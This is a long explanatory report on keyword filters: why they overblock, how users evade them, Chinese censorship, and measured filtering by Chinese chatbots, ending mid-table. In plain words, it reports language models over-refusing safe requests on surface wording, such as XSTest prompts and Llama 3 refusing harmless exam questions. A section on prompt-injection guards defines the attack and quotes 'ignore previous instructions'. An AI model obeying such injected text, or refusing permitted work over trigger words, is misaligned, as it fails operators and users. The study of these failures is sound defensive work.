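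For GPT-4o-mini, almost no method met both conditions. Respelling words as other known words met both only between 4.2 and 4.6 altered words, a range that contains no whole number. Sound-alikes remained understandable, but it took about five changes, the most tested, for half the statements to escape detection.

Fillies and colleagues argue that moderators benefit if users move from free paraphrase to fixed forms such as abbreviations, which should be easier to detect and harder for newcomers to understand. The figures for GPT-4o-mini don't support this. Abbreviations and paraphrases escaped detection at almost the same point, and the model interpreted the abbreviations much better.

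The experiment is only a rough guide to how people would cope. It used models in place of human readers, and all seven are from an older generation than today's leading models. Reconstructing the exact word is also harder than understanding the message, as it was for readers in the Weibo homophone experiment.

The detectors in this experiment also judged meaning. A simple keyword filter imposes a much weaker trade-off, because respelling one word can be enough to get past it and readers will hardly notice. Normalisation makes respelling less useful and pushes writers towards coded words, which are harder to understand.

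How much harder altered text is to understand depends on what readers already know. In the experiment, the same model acted as both reader and detector, so the reader could not recognize a code that the detector would miss. Members of real communities can use shared jokes and earlier conversations to follow alterations that would confuse a stranger. "Seggs" is now so familiar that readers understand it with almost no effort, but one of the creators interviewed in 2022 believed that TikTok had already learned what it meant. Whether the trade-off between evasion and readability applies when the intended reader is a language model is a separate question.

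## Overblocking: why most flagged messages can be harmless

Unlike people who write algospeak, those who set off a filter by accident usually haven't thought about it. When harmful messages are rare, these people can greatly outnumber the ones the operator wants to stop, even if the filter makes few mistakes.

### One million messages

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. The blocklist catches 80 of the 100. It also flags 1 percent of the 999,900 harmless messages because they contain a listed word, which makes 9,999 false alarms. The filter's precision, meaning the share of flagged messages that are harmful, is therefore 80 ÷ (80 + 9,999), or about 0.8 percent.

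Even if the list caught all 100 harmful messages, precision would still be about 1 percent. For half of the flagged messages to be harmful, the operator would have to cut false alarms from 1 in 100 harmless messages to about 1 in 12,500.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all messages that are harmful. The filter in this table catches 80 percent of harmful messages and flags 1 percent of harmless ones at every base rate.

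| Harmful messages per million | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 9,900 | 44.7% |
| 500,000 | 400,000 | 5,000 | 98.8% |

The last row resembles a test set in which half the examples are harmful, like the tweets that researchers collected about Operation Google. About 99 percent of the filter's flags would be correct in such a test, but about 99 percent would be wrong in the chatbot's traffic.

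Now suppose that people who send harmful messages learn to avoid the listed words, and the filter catches only 40 harmful messages. False alarms stay at 9,999 because the people who set them off haven't changed how they write, so precision falls to about 0.4 percent.

The operator can respond by adding the new variants to the list. Suppose ten coded words recover the 40 missed messages, but each word also appears in 500 harmless messages that the filter used to let through. The filter catches 80 harmful messages again, but its false alarms rise from 9,999 to 14,999. If the senders then switch to other words and the filter again catches only 40, precision falls below 0.3 percent. Unless the operator deletes the old entries, each round of additions increases the number of false alarms.

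The number of harmless messages a filter flags depends on the blocklist entry. Hardly anyone types "8qb4" by accident, so blocking it flags almost no harmless messages. By one estimate, blocking common homophones on Weibo would have produced tens of thousands of false matches a day per keyword.

### From Scunthorpe to health websites

In April 1996, people in the English town of Scunthorpe couldn't open accounts with the internet provider AOL because its profanity filter matched an obscene word in the second to fifth letters of the town's name. Programmers still call this kind of error the Scunthorpe problem. Another example is a filter that flags "Bombay" because it contains "bomb".

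Matching whole words prevents most such errors, but it doesn't help when the word has a harmless use, like "breast" in an article about cancer. Early research on web filters showed that those errors are more common on some topics than others.

For *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?* (2002), Richardson, Resnick and colleagues imitated teenagers' web searches, running 24 about health and six for pornography. They classified the results by hand and found 2,467 health pages and 516 pornographic ones. They also compiled a list of 586 leading health sites for teenagers. They then tested seven filtering products, six of them common in schools and libraries, at two or three levels of strictness.

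| Setting | Health sites blocked | Pornography blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 1.4% | 87% |
| Moderate | 5% | 90% |
| Most restrictive | 24% | 91% |

Switching from the loosest to the strictest setting would block about 20 more pornographic pages and about 560 more health pages in the search results. The setting mattered much more than the product. At the loosest setting, the products differed by less than two percentage points in the share of health sites they blocked.

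The average was 1.4 percent, but the rate also differed greatly between topics. Someone looking up diabetes would rarely have run into a blocked site, but even at the loosest setting, the products blocked about 10 percent of the health sites that came up for some searches related to sexuality, such as "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay".

The Kaiser Family Foundation's *See No Evil* (2002) says that filters can block pornography without significantly impeding access to health information, provided they aren't at their strictest settings. According to Government Technology, the foundation, a health charity now called KFF, spent $200,000 on the research, partly to find out how much of its own sexual health information the filters blocked. The mild conclusion is more credible because the foundation had a reason to look for overblocking.

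Commercial web filters also sort whole sites into categories, so keywords didn't cause all of these errors. School records obtained twenty years later allow a closer look at individual words. WIRED's *Inside America's School Internet Censorship Machine* (2023) analysed nearly 13.6 million blocking records from the public schools of Albuquerque, New Mexico. The district's usual filter, GoGuardian, blocked an average of 4,335 network requests a day. In the summer of 2023 the district switched to Blocksi, which blocked more than 137,000 a day, about 32 times as many.

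Much of what the filters blocked was pop-ups, advertisements and spam, and opening one page can send many requests, so these counts don't measure how many harmless pages were blocked. But the records show that the keyword "assault", which the district had added to Blocksi's list, stopped students from opening news articles at least 90 times. It also seems to have blocked a page about Pueblo history and some fan art for *The Hobbit*.

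Blocksi's chief executive told WIRED that the company wouldn't recommend listing "assault", because of the unintended blocks, and that the district was responsible for its own settings. District employees had added the keywords and web domains that accounted for more than 57 percent of what Blocksi blocked. The records don't separate keywords from domains, so keywords alone could account for a much smaller share.

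GoGuardian says it uses machine learning to assess a page's content and context, but it blocked a student's one-word search for "gay". The district's technology director guessed that the results page had listed gay bars, which triggered a rule against alcohol. While she was being interviewed, she received an automatic alert about a student who had searched for "how to draw grass", apparently because "grass" can mean marijuana.

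Students and teachers notice these errors. In a 2023 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, 71 percent of students in schools with filters said that blocking sometimes made it hard to complete assignments, and 57 percent of teachers agreed. The Markup's *Online censorship in schools is more pervasive than expected, new data shows* (2025) reports about 70 percent for both groups. Such surveys can show that the problem is widespread, but not how often it affects each student, because a student who is wrongly blocked once a term may give the same answer as one who is wrongly blocked every day.

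### Advertisers' lists and the news

Many advertisers give websites a list of words and refuse to advertise on any page that contains one. News publishers suffer most, since they write about crime, war and accidents every day, and the words for those subjects have many other uses.

AdExchanger's *Keyword Blocking Demonetized More Than Half Of Reuters’ Brand-Safe Stories* (2026) describes a test by the news agency Reuters and Integral Ad Science (IAS), a company that rates web pages for advertisers. They took Reuters pages that IAS's semantic classifier had approved and checked them against a typical keyword list. The list would have blocked 54 percent of the pages in the news section and about 4 percent in the lifestyle section. One lifestyle article, about the filming of *The Devil Wears Prada 2*, had the word "shot" in its web address.

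Counting pages can understate or overstate the effect, because some pages attract many more readers than others. The few lifestyle pages that the list would have blocked accounted for 13.5 percent of the advertisements shown in that section. IAS has a financial interest in the result, since it sells the classifier as the alternative to keyword lists. The test also assumes that every page the classifier approved was harmless.

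It is unclear how much advertising the lists stop. IAS told AdExchanger that keywords alone block 0.25 percent of the ads that pass through its system. Reuters said that advertisers use extensive lists "in the majority of cases". Both statements could be true if most advertisers combine keywords with other checks, or if IAS's customers mostly advertise on non-news sites.

Publishers' own figures vary with the news. Reach, the largest British publisher, found that advertisers' lists had misclassified 45 percent of its coverage of the Euro 2024 football final and 47 percent of its coverage of the 2025 Super Bowl, according to The Media Leader's *Newsworks revives Back Don’t Block campaign as keyword blocklist fears rise*. Football reporters can hardly avoid words such as "shoot", "attack", "strike" and "injured". Digiday reported that on an ordinary January day a few years earlier, three keywords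 alone excluded 15 percent of the 3,000 articles Reach had published.

Advertisers' lists go out of date, as those of Chinese chat apps do. During the 2024 Olympics, publishers lost advertising because many advertisers still blocked the word "Paris". The Media Leader traces the entry to the terrorist attacks of 2015, while a Reuters manager quoted by AdExchanger blames the Notre-Dame fire of 2019. Different advertisers may have added it for different reasons. The longest list that Newsworks, a British trade body, has seen contains over 34,000 words in 22 languages.

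Estimates of the total cost are less reliable than these examples. A study that the security company CHEQ commissioned from the University of Baltimore's business school found that keywords wrongly blocked 57 percent of neutral or positive articles. To estimate lost revenue, the researchers multiplied this by the share of news pages that were safe for advertisers (40 percent) and the share of advertisements on premium news sites that were subject to keyword lists (80 percent), which gives about 18 percent. This assumes that the lists are equally common on safe and unsafe pages. It may also overstate the loss, because an advertisement blocked from one article may appear on another.

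Most rating companies now say they use AI to judge a page's meaning. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (Smith, Grossman and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings from three of the biggest, IAS, DoubleVerify and Oracle, for 4,352 articles on 51 news sites. Forty-four percent of the articles were rated unsafe by at least one company. The three companies disagreed on about 42 percent of the articles that all of them rated.

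The companies define "unsafe" differently, so when their ratings disagree, neither is necessarily wrong. An advertiser may also have good reasons to avoid an accurate report of a murder. But replacing keywords with a classifier evidently hasn't settled which news is suitable for advertising.

### The word list that cleaned C4

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is an early language-model dataset of web pages that Google researchers collected in 2019 and used to train models such as T5. To remove offensive language, they deleted every page that contained even one word from a public list called the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

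In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues rebuilt the collection without this step to see what was missing. The list had removed 30 million of 395 million pages, or under 8 percent, but those pages held 42 billion of the 198 billion words and word fragments, or 21 percent. On average, the deleted pages were more than three times as long as those that remained. A long page has more chances to contain a listed word, and one was enough to delete the whole page.

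Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. The list may have correctly removed more than 31 percent of the pages, since it was also meant to remove hateful text, but many of the deleted pages were clearly harmless.

The researchers then used a program trained on tweets to estimate which variety of English each page was written in.

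| Variety of English | Share of pages the list removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The program classified the text without any information about who wrote it. It may also have used some of the listed words as clues to dialect, which would exaggerate the differences. Even so, the gap between 42 and 6 percent is large.

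After filtering, only 0.07 percent of the pages in C4 were in African American English. The list accounts for little of this shortage. If it removed 42 percent of such pages, they made up only about 0.11 percent of the pages before it was applied. Most of the shortage must have come from the sources, the earlier filters or the way the program classified pages.

Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were also more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity. In a small sample of deleted pages, most were the kind of text the list was meant to remove, but 22 percent of those with the word "lesbian" and 36 percent of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. These included pages about same-sex marriage and dating, which were missing from the C4 training data.

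### Guard models that lean on a word

A trained guard model has no blocklist, but it can learn to treat some words almost as if they were on one. This has happened to guards against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a text so that a language model obeys them instead of its operator. The best-known example begins "ignore previous instructions". If attacks in the training data often contain "ignore" and harmless texts rarely do, the model can score well in training by relying on that word, which researchers call shortcut learning.

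A blocklist flags every message that contains a listed word, and the operator can find the entry and delete it. In a trained model, a word only raises the probability of a flag, and the rest of the sentence may outweigh it. Even the operator can't look up which words have this effect and has to find them by testing.

*PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for overblocking and a way to reduce it. The figures here come from the paper's first version, *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024). The test, NotInject, has 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three words typical of attacks. The researchers chose the words by comparing word frequencies in attacks and ordinary requests, then had a language model and three security specialists remove unsuitable candidates. One guard, ProtectAIv2, mistook a question about whether to ignore a warning in some code for an attack.

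| Model | NotInject sentences wrongly flagged | Other harmless texts wrongly flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99% | 73% | 97% |
| Fmops | 94% | 65% | 94% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 43% | 14% | 49% |
| LakeraGuard | 12% | 9% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 9% | 79% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 0.3% | 5% | 28% |
| InjecGuard | 13% | 14% | 77% |

PromptGuard and Fmops caught nearly all the attacks, but they also flagged most harmless texts, whether or not those texts contained typical attack words. LlamaGuard3 made almost no errors on NotInject, but it missed most attacks, probably because its makers designed it to detect harmful content in general.

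These figures look worse when attacks are rare. If 100 of a million messages were attacks and ProtectAIv2 performed as it did in this test, it would catch 49 of them and flag about 138,000 harmless messages. Its precision would be about 0.04 percent, far below the imaginary blocklist's. The harmless texts in the test may be harder to judge than everyday messages, but even a tenth of that false alarm rate would exceed the blocklist's 1 percent.

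Li and Liu trained their own guard model, then tested it on each entry in its vocabulary separately. A single word can't be an attack, so any word the model flagged was a false positive. They had another model write 1,000 harmless sentences containing these words, added them to the training data and retrained the guard from scratch. Errors on NotInject fell from 36 to 13 percent, and the share of attacks caught rose slightly, from 76 to 77 percent. The operator of a blocklist can't make the same correction, because deleting "ignore" from the list would also let through the attacks that contain it.

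Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, checked how much of the overblocking was caused by the trigger words themselves. They tested five guards on the 113 NotInject sentences with three trigger words, then removed those words and tested the sentences again.

| Guard | Ordinary harmless texts flagged | Sentences with three trigger words flagged | Same sentences without those words |
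|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Li, Yu and colleagues conclude that surface patterns drive the errors. The table supports this for ProtectAIv2, where removing the words eliminated about three-quarters of the extra false alarms. It eliminated less than a quarter for LakeraGuard and almost none for Deepset. Those two guards must have reacted mostly to something else in the sentences, perhaps their topic or the odd grammar that removing the words left.

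LakeraGuard's 58.5 percent is also hard to reconcile with the earlier study, in which it wrongly flagged only about 42 of 339 sentences. Even if all 42 had contained three trigger words, they would have been only 37 percent of the sentences with three trigger words. The company that sells LakeraGuard may have changed it between the studies, or the researchers may have used different settings.

Unlike a blocklist, a trained model can also learn shortcuts unrelated to words, such as refusing text because it appears late in a prompt. Some developers train the language model itself to resist injections, which often appear there. After one such training method, Llama 3 refused 6 percent of harmless exam questions when they came first in a prompt and 90 percent when they came second.

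Several newer guards rely much less on trigger words. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma flagged none of the NotInject sentences. Granite flagged 1.8 percent of those with one trigger word and 10.6 percent of those with three, while Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.5 percent. These guards target unsafe content in general, so their low error rates on NotInject, like LlamaGuard3's, don't show that they would catch injections.

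Language models can make the same kind of mistake when they refuse requests. A model might, for example, refuse to answer a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Researchers often measure this with XSTest, a benchmark of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. As *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) explains, the safe prompts resemble unsafe requests, so refusing one counts as an over-refusal. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 59 percent for XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 8 percent for ordinary harmless requests.

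Like NotInject, XSTest consists of sentences that researchers chose because they were likely to cause errors. The results measure how strongly a model reacts to such wording, but not how often it refuses harmless requests in everyday use, which also depends on how often people write such sentences. Nurses, novelists and security engineers write them more often than most people.

### Who bears the cost, and whether they can rephrase

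Suppose the million messages in the first example came from 100,000 people who sent ten each. If 1,000 of them use listed words in their work and receive half the false alarms, the filter stops about half of their messages. It stops only about one in 200 of everyone else's, so most users would consider it harmless.

Real filters have had this uneven effect. In the 2023 school survey, LGBTQ students reported more trouble with blocked content than other students. Smith and colleagues cite a study of a tool that rated social media creators for advertisers. It gave LGBTQ creators worse "family friendly" ratings because "gay" and "queer" were on its word list. School filters also affect poorer students more, because they are more likely to depend on a school laptop. Some students in Albuquerque brought their own computers to avoid the filter, but others couldn't, or their school didn't allow it.

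False alarms on a chatbot often do little harm, because a user whose message gets blocked can rephrase it. If each of the 9,999 false alarms takes 30 seconds to deal with, users lose about 83 hours in total, or roughly one hour for every harmful message caught. That could be worthwhile if the harmful messages are dangerous enough. Once evasion halves the number of harmful messages caught, users lose about two hours for each one.

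But rephrasing only works if people know that a word caused the block and can guess which one. Digiday reported that news publishers generally don't learn why a keyword tool has blocked a page. When a word list removed pages from C4, the people who wrote them had no way of knowing. And when a program sends documents to a language model automatically, there may be nobody to reword them.

Some subjects also have no other name. The filter blocked one Albuquerque student's search for "Obergefell v. Hodges ruling", the Supreme Court decision on same-sex marriage, and another's search for "suicide prevention". If one person in ten gives up after a false alarm, about 1,000 people in the example go without an answer so that the filter can catch 80 messages, and a few of those people may have needed the answer badly.

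Another possible remedy is to ask for an exception. When the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory library filters in 2003, one reason was that patrons could ask a librarian to unblock a site. Albuquerque's schools also accept such requests, but several students told WIRED that they wouldn't feel comfortable asking. Trying again can also be risky. The software may alert a teacher, and China's standard for generative AI requires providers to suspend users who repeatedly enter banned content.

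The argument from rephrasing also weakens the case for the filter. If a harmless user can get past it by changing a word, so can a harmful one, who has more reason to try and is more likely to know the filter exists.

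## Why filters that leak stay in use

A keyword filter can be useful even if almost anyone can get past it by changing a word. Evidence from China suggests that most people who could evade a filter don't bother. A leaky filter can also reduce the amount human censors have to read and help a company show a regulator that it has tried to comply.

### Small costs and people who don't bother

Margaret Roberts's *Censored* (2018) describes much of Chinese censorship as friction, meaning that it makes information take more time, money and effort to get. People can get around the Great Firewall, for example, with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through a computer abroad, and ordinary users run little risk of punishment. In a 2015 survey of Chinese city dwellers, about 60 percent had used the internet, and 52 percent of those knew about the firewall and that there were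 ways around it. Only about one in six of the people who knew had ever gotten around it, or 5 percent of the whole sample. The reasons people gave for not doing so were mostly that they didn't know how or saw no point, rather than fear.

Students gave similar answers in an earlier experiment at two Beijing universities, reported in Roberts's *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (2014). Only 8 percent of them often used a VPN. Among the rest, five cited government regulation, while most said getting around the firewall was "too annoying". Some may have been reluctant to admit fear to a researcher, but annoyance is a believable reason.

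Google's decline in China suggests that small delays can matter a lot. After Google stopped censoring its search results in 2010, the government let through only about a quarter of requests for Gmail and Google's social network. Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from almost 25 percent in 2010 to 3 percent in 2013. Most of the young Gmail users Roberts interviewed had switched to Chinese providers, and many didn't know that the government had caused the delays. But the government also blocked Google's uncensored Hong Kong search site, and Google may already have been losing to its Chinese rival Baidu, so the delays weren't the only cause of the decline.

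The censors' working hours are a better test. Roberts counted social media posts about 120 self-immolations by Tibetans between 2011 and 2013. Censors removed about 80 percent of the posts, but fewer censors seem to work at weekends. Self-immolations at weekends led to significantly more posts, even after Roberts allowed for the person's age, whether they were a monk and how recently the previous self-immolation had happened. Slower deletion probably gave people more time to read and repost the news, although people may also have more time for social media at weekends.

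A word list can create friction outside politics too. The pornography site Pornhub has a list of more than 28,000 banned search terms, according to the *reThink chatbot evaluation* page of the IWF, a British charity that works against child sexual abuse material. From March 2022, British users who searched for one of these terms saw a warning and a chatbot that directed them to a support service. Searches for child sexual abuse material fell, and most sessions that triggered the warning didn't appear to include another such search. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) reports that the chatbot appeared 2.8 million times by August 2023 and led to 1,656 requests for information and support. Some people may have switched to unlisted words or another site, so the fall in searches could overstate the benefit.

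### Casual and determined users

A leaky filter stops casual users much more often than determined ones. Suppose people make 100 attempts to get banned text past a filter. Ninety come from casual users, who mostly write the plain word and give up if it fails. Ten come from determined users, who look for another wording. If the filter stops 80 percent of the casual attempts and 5 percent of the determined ones, it stops 72.5 of the 100 (72 + 0.5). Determined users then make 10 percent of the attempts but about 35 percent of those that succeed (9.5 of 27.5).

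If every success does the same amount of harm, the filter prevents 72.5 percent of the harm. That assumption might be roughly true of swearing in a game's chat. But if a determined user's success does *k* times as much harm as a casual user's, the filter prevents a share equal to (72 + 0.5*k*) ÷ (90 + 10*k*).

| Harm from one determined success, compared with one casual success | Share of total harm prevented |
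|---|---|
| The same | 72.5% |
| 10 times as much | 40.5% |
| 100 times as much | 11.2% |
| 1,000 times as much | 5.7% |

If one success by a determined person is enough to cause harm, the filter is practically useless. It stops 5 percent of determined attempts, so the chance that it stops all ten is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. Even a filter that stopped 95 percent would have a 40 percent chance of letting at least one through. To reduce that chance to 1 percent, it would have to stop 99.9 percent. These figures are for independent attempts, and someone who learns from each failure would do better.

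News of a protest is closer to the first case, because a few well-informed people threaten a government much less than a crowd does. *Censored* argues that a leaky firewall even helps the Chinese government, because it separates sceptical people from the wider public they would need to reach, and because the small group that gets around it is easier to watch. Instructions for making a weapon are closer to the other extreme, since one person may need to obtain them only once.

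### Two kinds of durability

A filter's durability can mean how long each entry keeps matching the messages it was meant to stop, or how long the whole filter keeps reducing the number that get through. The filter can last much longer than its entries. An entry such as "thirtieth anniversary" soon becomes obsolete, but Chinese companies keep filtering discussion of the 1989 killings by adding new entries.

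The reverse can also happen. Suppose half of the casual users in the example learn a substitute that the filter always misses. The filter then stops 36 casual attempts instead of 72, so its total falls from 72.5 to 36.5. It is about half as effective, even though every entry still matches the same word as before.

How long a filter keeps working therefore depends on how easily casual users can copy determined ones. For example, Weibo users who came late to the Beijing taxi driver story could pick up substitutes for the driver's name that others were already using, without knowing that Weibo was censoring the name.

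An operator can also make old blocklist entries useful again, for example by checking for their homophones. Homophones reportedly helped Weibo posts stay up longer in 2015. Batke and Edelson report in *Service-Level Censorship* that Baidu and Tencent, the company behind WeChat, had begun checking for homophones by 2021. This largely removed the advantage on the two companies' services. But Weibo users were still writing homophones in 2022.

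### Automated review on 100 Chinese sites

A filter that can't make good decisions might still help people make them by selecting what they should read. King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*, tested how well Chinese social media sites did this. They opened two accounts on each of 100 sites and submitted 1,200 different posts between April and July 2013. Some posts were about events linked to protest, such as villagers' clashes with police over land for a golf course. Others were about government policies or scandals without such a link. For each event, assistants wrote some posts that supported the government and some that criticised it.

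The researchers also built their own site to see how the censorship software worked. They bought a web address, rented server space and installed one of China's most popular forum programs, but kept the site closed to outsiders. Automated review was off by default, but an operator could turn it on for things such as specific keywords, users, internet addresses or times of day. The companies' support staff readily explained how to satisfy the government, and recommended hiring two or three censors for every 50,000 users. From this ratio, the researchers estimated that Chinese internet companies employed between 50,000 and 75,000 censors.

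In the experiment, 66 of the 100 sites automatically held at least some posts for a human censor to approve or reject, usually within a day or two. They held 40 percent of all the posts the researchers submitted, and 63 percent of those never appeared. Review therefore blocked about a quarter of the submissions, or roughly 300 posts.

The software held a lot of text but selected it badly. Sites were 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to censor posts about events linked to protest than other posts. The software's choice of which posts to hold accounted for only 0.3 percentage points of this difference. Human censors' decisions accounted for almost all of it, whether or not the software had held a post first.

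The software also held posts that supported the government slightly more often than critical ones in nine of the 12 topics, though most of these differences could be due to chance. Posts praising a new anti-corruption policy used the word "corruption" more often than posts attacking it, and that word was among those most closely associated with review, along with "government", "masses", "law" and "China". A software provider had given King and colleagues a keyword list dated April 2013, which contained every word they had identified that related to earlier events.

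The experiment was a hard test for a word list. The researchers say they used the same keywords in the posts they compared, and nearly all the posts dealt with politics or public scandals. The lists couldn't distinguish posts about protests from posts about policy debates. But the experiment doesn't show whether they could separate political posts from posts about football or recipes, which alone would save censors a great deal of reading.

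### How fast Weibo deleted what got through

Weibo had too many posts for people to read them all. *The Velocity of Censorship* (Zhu, Phipps and colleagues, 2013) put the number at 70,000 a minute. If one person could read 50 posts a minute, Weibo would have needed 1,400 people reading at any given time, or 4,200 working in eight-hour shifts.

Suppose 70,000 posts arrive each minute and one in 1,000 is unwanted. A keyword filter that catches half of the unwanted posts and flags 1 percent of the harmless ones would flag 35 unwanted posts and about 699 harmless ones each minute. Its precision would be below 5 percent, but censors reading the flagged posts would find an unwanted one about once in every 21, instead of once in every 1,000. If each censor read about 50 posts a minute, 15 at a time could read everything the filter flagged, which would take a staff of 45 working in shifts. The other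 35 unwanted posts would get through each minute, so the censors would need a way to remove them later.

To see how Weibo did this, the researchers followed about 3,500 users whose posts it had often deleted. They checked the accounts every minute from 20 July to 8 September 2012 and collected 2.38 million posts. Weibo deleted 4.5 percent of them in a way that only the company could. Another 8.3 percent disappeared for reasons that may include users deleting their own posts.

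| Time after posting | Share of Weibo's deletions completed |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 5% |
| 30 minutes | Almost 30% |
| 1 day | More than 90% |

Some deletions came a month or more after the post. The true share of late deletions may be higher, because the researchers could see only each user's 50 most recent posts. The deletion speed may also be unusual, since users with more deleted posts tended to lose them faster, perhaps because Weibo was watching them more closely than most.

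Zhu and colleagues also submitted their own posts containing listed words, and Weibo responded in three ways. It rejected some posts with an explanation. It held others, one for more than five hours, while telling the user that there was a delay in "server data synchronization". It published some so that only the user could see them. They concluded that Weibo had several keyword lists, each with its own response.

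Once Weibo had found an unwanted post, it could search for others like it. In more than 82 percent of cases, it deleted the reposts of a message at almost the same time. It also seems to have searched old posts for new keywords. On 22 August 2012, it deleted 14 posts, some several weeks old, within a few minutes because they contained an insulting respelling of "Celestial Empire", a nickname for China. At 3:25 one morning in July, it began deleting 44 posts by different users that mentioned "37 people", a reported death toll from floods in Beijing, and it finished within five minutes.

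Once censors notice a coded word, they can delete old posts that used it, so a slow blocklist is less of a problem for them. Deletion can't undo what people have already read, though. Zhu and colleagues suggest that Weibo left some new expressions alone while only a few friends used them, and acted once the expressions spread. They describe this as "just enough" censorship to satisfy the government without driving users away.

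### A list as proof of effort

A filter can satisfy the government even if it leaks. Chinese companies generally have to write their own blocklists, and they are liable even for banned content they didn't know was illegal. As Batke and Edelson point out, an official list would be a "get-out-of-jail-free card", because a company could blame the list for anything it missed. A company can't use its own list as an excuse, but it can show the list to an inspector.

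Inspecting a keyword list is also much easier than measuring its effects. An assessor can count the entries and check the date of the last update. To count misses, the assessor would first have to find the harmful messages the filter failed to recognise. China's standard for generative AI, from the State Administration for Market Regulation, sets minimum numbers of keywords but no maximum miss rate for the check on user input.

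Individual employees may want this protection as much as their companies do. In the experiment on 100 sites, government-run sites held the largest share of posts for review and private sites the smallest. King and colleagues explain that a government employee who fails to stop a protest can lose their job immediately, while the state usually can't fire a private company's staff directly. Private sites also need to attract users. They conclude that government employees use a "highly error prone methodology to try to protect themselves". This account rests on interviews and other qualitative evidence, but it would explain why the sites kept software that barely helped censors choose what to censor.

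Such protection has limits, because a regulator can also test how well a company's filtering works. In 2020, according to purchasing records that Batke and Edelson cite, China's internet regulator hired a research institute to build a system that would post illegal material on commercial platforms and record how they responded. A long keyword list wouldn't do much to protect a company that failed that test. The records don't show how often the regulator has used the system.

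A filter that serves as proof of effort can stay in use even if it stops almost nothing, so its continued use is weak evidence that it works. The weekend study and the fall in searches on Pornhub are better evidence because they measure what people did.

### When blocking backfires

Friction can also make people more interested in what a censor wants to hide. In Roberts's experiment, 150 students chose blog posts to read from a list covering four current topics. Some students got an error page, like those Chinese sites show for deleted posts, when they first opened a post on one of the topics. These students were more likely to choose another post on the same topic next and to say the government should reduce censorship. The effect on their reading was strongest among those who recognised the page as censorship, and wasn't statistically significant among those who blamed a technical fault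 or thought the blogger had removed the post.

A censor can avoid this reaction by hiding the block, as Weibo did when it made some posts visible only to their authors. But then people whose posts are blocked by mistake don't find out, so they have no reason to rephrase them.

A sudden block, by contrast, can lead people to use VPNs even if they have no interest in the banned subject. China blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. In a sample of posts tagged with locations in mainland China, the block cut the number of people posting each day by almost half, from an average of 6,368 to 3,376. But the people who stayed needed a VPN, and one VPN app rose from 1,229th to sixth place among iPhone downloads in China in a single day.

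Someone who installs a VPN to reach one blocked site can then reach all of them. Stanford FSI's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* reports that many new users came for entertainment and soon began exploring banned political material. Crises can also increase evasion. VPN downloads rose after the 2015 chemical explosion in Tianjin, and *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) describes another increase in evasion during the pandemic.

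A keyword filter can cause the same problem if it blocks something harmless that many people want to say, because they may learn to send screenshots instead. Suppose a new entry leads 20 of the 90 casual users in the example to learn such a method, and the filter then stops only 5 percent of their attempts. It would stop 57.5 attempts in total, 56 by the remaining casual users and 1.5 by everyone else, down from 72.5 before the operator added the entry.

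A censor can respond to a new evasion method by making it harder to use. VPN users in China began reporting more difficulty in November 2014, and the government reportedly upgraded the firewall in January 2015. It is unclear whether this was a response to the people who had installed VPNs to keep using Instagram.

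## Keyword filters on chatbots: what measurements found

WeChat and Weibo filter what users write. A chatbot's replies are written by the company's own model, and nobody knows exactly what a reply will contain until the model has written it. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) measured how five Chinese chatbots filter both users' messages and the models' replies in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*.

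### Five chatbots and 6,000 tests

The researchers drew up 80 questions with three experts on Chinese censorship. They wrote each one in English, in the Simplified characters of mainland China and in the Traditional characters common in Taiwan, which made 240 queries. They tested five chatbots: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. Between 9 and 16 March 2025, a program typed every query into each chatbot's website five times, opening a new chat each time, for a total of 6,000 tests.

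Users often can't tell from the screen why a question went unanswered. On DeepSeek, for example, a block on the question can look the same as a block on the answer or a refusal by the model. The researchers therefore also decrypted the traffic between their own browser and the services. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen labelled their blocks with codes such as "content_filter", and the traffic showed whether a search or reply had already begun. Doubao and Baidu-Chat labelled blocks less explicitly, so the researchers inferred them from other signs, such as a stock apology that arrived all at once instead of word by word.

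| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese | Total blocked, of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 |
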